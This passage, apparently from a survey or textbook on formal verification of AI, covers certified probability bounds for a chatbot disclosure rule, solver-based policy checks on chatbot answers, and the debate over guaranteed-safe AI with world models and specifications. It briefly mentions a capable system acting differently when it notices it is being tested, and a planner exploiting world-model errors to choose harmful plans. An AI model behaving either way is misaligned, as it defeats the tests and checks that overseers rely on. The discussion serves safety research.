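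Suppose someone asks "Are you human?", and the reply must not contain the word "yes". The model starts with "No" with probability 0.80, "Yes" with probability 0.05, and something else with probability 0.15. Every reply that starts with "Yes" breaks the rule, so the probability of satisfying it is at most 0.95. After "No", the reply ends with probability 0.90, so the complete reply "No" has probability 0.72. This reply satisfies the rule, which makes 0.72 a lower bound. The remaining 0.23 belongs to beginnings that could still lead to either result, and the verifier examines their continuations until the two bounds are close enough.

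An unlucky sample cannot make these bounds wrong, as it can with a confidence interval. In tests on three safety tasks with five openly available models, *BEAVER* certified more prompts as risky than a sampling-based verifier did, and used less computation. A certificate for a range of prompts still depends on a random sample of them, but the result for each sampled prompt is exact.

The bounds apply to the formal property, which may not match the rule. For example, if the property is that a reply to "Are you human?" doesn't contain "yes", then "Of course I am" satisfies it but breaks the disclosure rule, while "People often ask, and yes, I'm a machine" violates it but follows the rule. Developers could use a second language model to judge the meaning of each reply, but the certificate would then cover that model's judgement, including its mistakes.

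### Checking each answer against a policy

A company can also check every chatbot answer before the customer sees it, for example with Automated Reasoning checks, a feature of Amazon's Bedrock cloud service. A language model first translates a policy document into logical rules, which people can inspect and correct. When the chatbot answers a question, a language model translates the conversation into the variables used in those rules, and a solver determines whether the answer follows from them.

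Suppose the policy is that staff can take parental leave exactly when they work full-time and have been with the company for at least twelve months. As a formula, this is

leave = full_time and (months ≥ 12).

The chatbot tells three employees that they can take leave.

| What the employee said | Verdict on the answer |
|---|---|
| Full-time, 14 months | follows from the policy |
| Full-time, 10 months | contradicts the policy |
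| 14 months, hours not mentioned | depends on a missing fact |

For the second employee, the solver finds no values that satisfy the policy, the facts and the answer together. For the third, some values make the answer true and others make it false, so the chatbot should ask about the hours.

Amazon advertises an accuracy of up to 99%. Suppose 500 of 10,000 answers are wrong, and a check misjudges 1% of the wrong answers and 1% of the correct ones. It stops 495 wrong answers, lets five through, and blocks 95 correct ones. This would be a large improvement for a help desk, but it does not prove that customers never get a wrong answer.

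The solver's part is exact, so nearly all errors should come from translation. The policy may allow leave "after twelve months, or earlier with a manager's approval", and if the translation drops the exception, the solver will reject correct answers. An employee may write "I started last spring", which the translator has to turn into a number of months. If the chatbot adds that the leave is on full pay, the solver cannot check this unless the rules have a variable for pay. Translating the text several times and accepting only matching results catches random mistakes, but a model can misread an ambiguous sentence the same way every time.

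The disclosure rule is a hard case for this method. Its formula is short:

if asked_if_machine, then says_machine.

The translator does the only difficult step, which is deciding whether the two variables are true. It has the same role as the specification network that detects stop signs, and the solver cannot correct the translator's mistakes.

### Guaranteed safe AI

All these methods concern labels or text. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues propose guarantees about an AI system's effects on the world. In their approach, a world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The neural network controllers in earlier sections fit this pattern, but the dispute is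 about general-purpose AI.

The case for the proposal starts with the weakness of testing, especially for a capable system, which might notice the test and behave differently. A proof covers every situation in the world model, including those nobody thought of. A small program can check the proof no matter who wrote it, so an AI system that nobody understands could submit a plan with a proof that the plan is safe. People would have to trust the checker, the specification and the world model, but not the AI.

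Critics answer that nobody can make the specification or the world model good enough. One example is the specification that a chatbot's advice must not injure anyone. Casadio and colleagues mention the question of whether certain painkillers are safe to take with a glass of wine. The answer depends on the drug, the dose and the person's liver, and any harm depends on whether the person follows the advice. Nobody has a formula for "injure" that covers all such cases.

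Proponents can reply that a specification is useful even if it leaves out most of what people care about. The rule for an AI that runs a chemical reactor could be that the pressure never exceeds ten bar. The world model would then need to include the chemistry and the valves but not the economy. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* argues more generally that a world model need not be complete, because the detail it needs depends on the specification and on how people use the system.

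This reply works well for the reactor but poorly for a chatbot, which affects the world mainly through the people who read its text. Under the proposal, the world model should cover all relevant effects and, where feasible, err on the side of caution. The most cautious assumption about readers is that they might do anything. Under that assumption, any recipe could lead to a poisoning, and only a chatbot that never answers is provably safe. If the model instead assumes that readers behave sensibly, the chatbot can give useful answers, but the guarantee fails when a reader doesn't.

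The proposal also allows several world models with different probabilities, which makes the uncertainty explicit but does not remove it. Suppose developers are 99% sure that at least one of their models is adequate, and that the chance of a disaster is at most one in a million if so. The overall chance of a disaster is then at most

0.99 · 0.000001 + 0.01 · 1 ≈ 0.01.

The guarantee is about 1%, and a better proof would hardly change it, because almost all of the remaining risk is that every model is wrong.

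A powerful planner makes errors in a world model more dangerous. Suppose one plan in 10,000 is harmful but the model rates it as safe and highly effective. A person who considers ten plans will probably never encounter one of these. An AI that searches a million plans will find about a hundred, and will tend to choose one of them because the model rates them so highly. This is one reason high predictive accuracy is not enough to ensure safety. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, similarly concludes that accuracy alone does not show that a world model is safe, because errors in observation, memory or planning can lead to unsafe decisions.

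Proponents have two answers. The first is to use a model that overestimates every danger. Such a model never rates a harmful plan as safe, so the planner has no such error to exploit, but this leads back to the chatbot that never answers. The second is to keep improving the model. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that agents should learn world models that people can analyse formally, and should detect and correct deviations while operating. It cites work in which researchers measured how far a learned model departs from its environment. But an error measured in familiar situations can be larger in new ones, and detecting a deviation helps only if there is still time to act, as with the car's backup brake.

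The proponents' best point is that every other approach also depends on assumptions about the world. Developers who rely on tests assume that the tests resemble real use, often without writing this down. An explicit world model gives critics specific assumptions to challenge. This is an argument for stating assumptions and proving what follows from them, but it does not show that anyone can state adequate assumptions for a general-purpose chatbot. On present evidence, the critics are right about such chatbots. The proposal is reasonable for machines with a narrow task and well-understood physics, although verifiers cannot yet settle every requirement even for small controllers.
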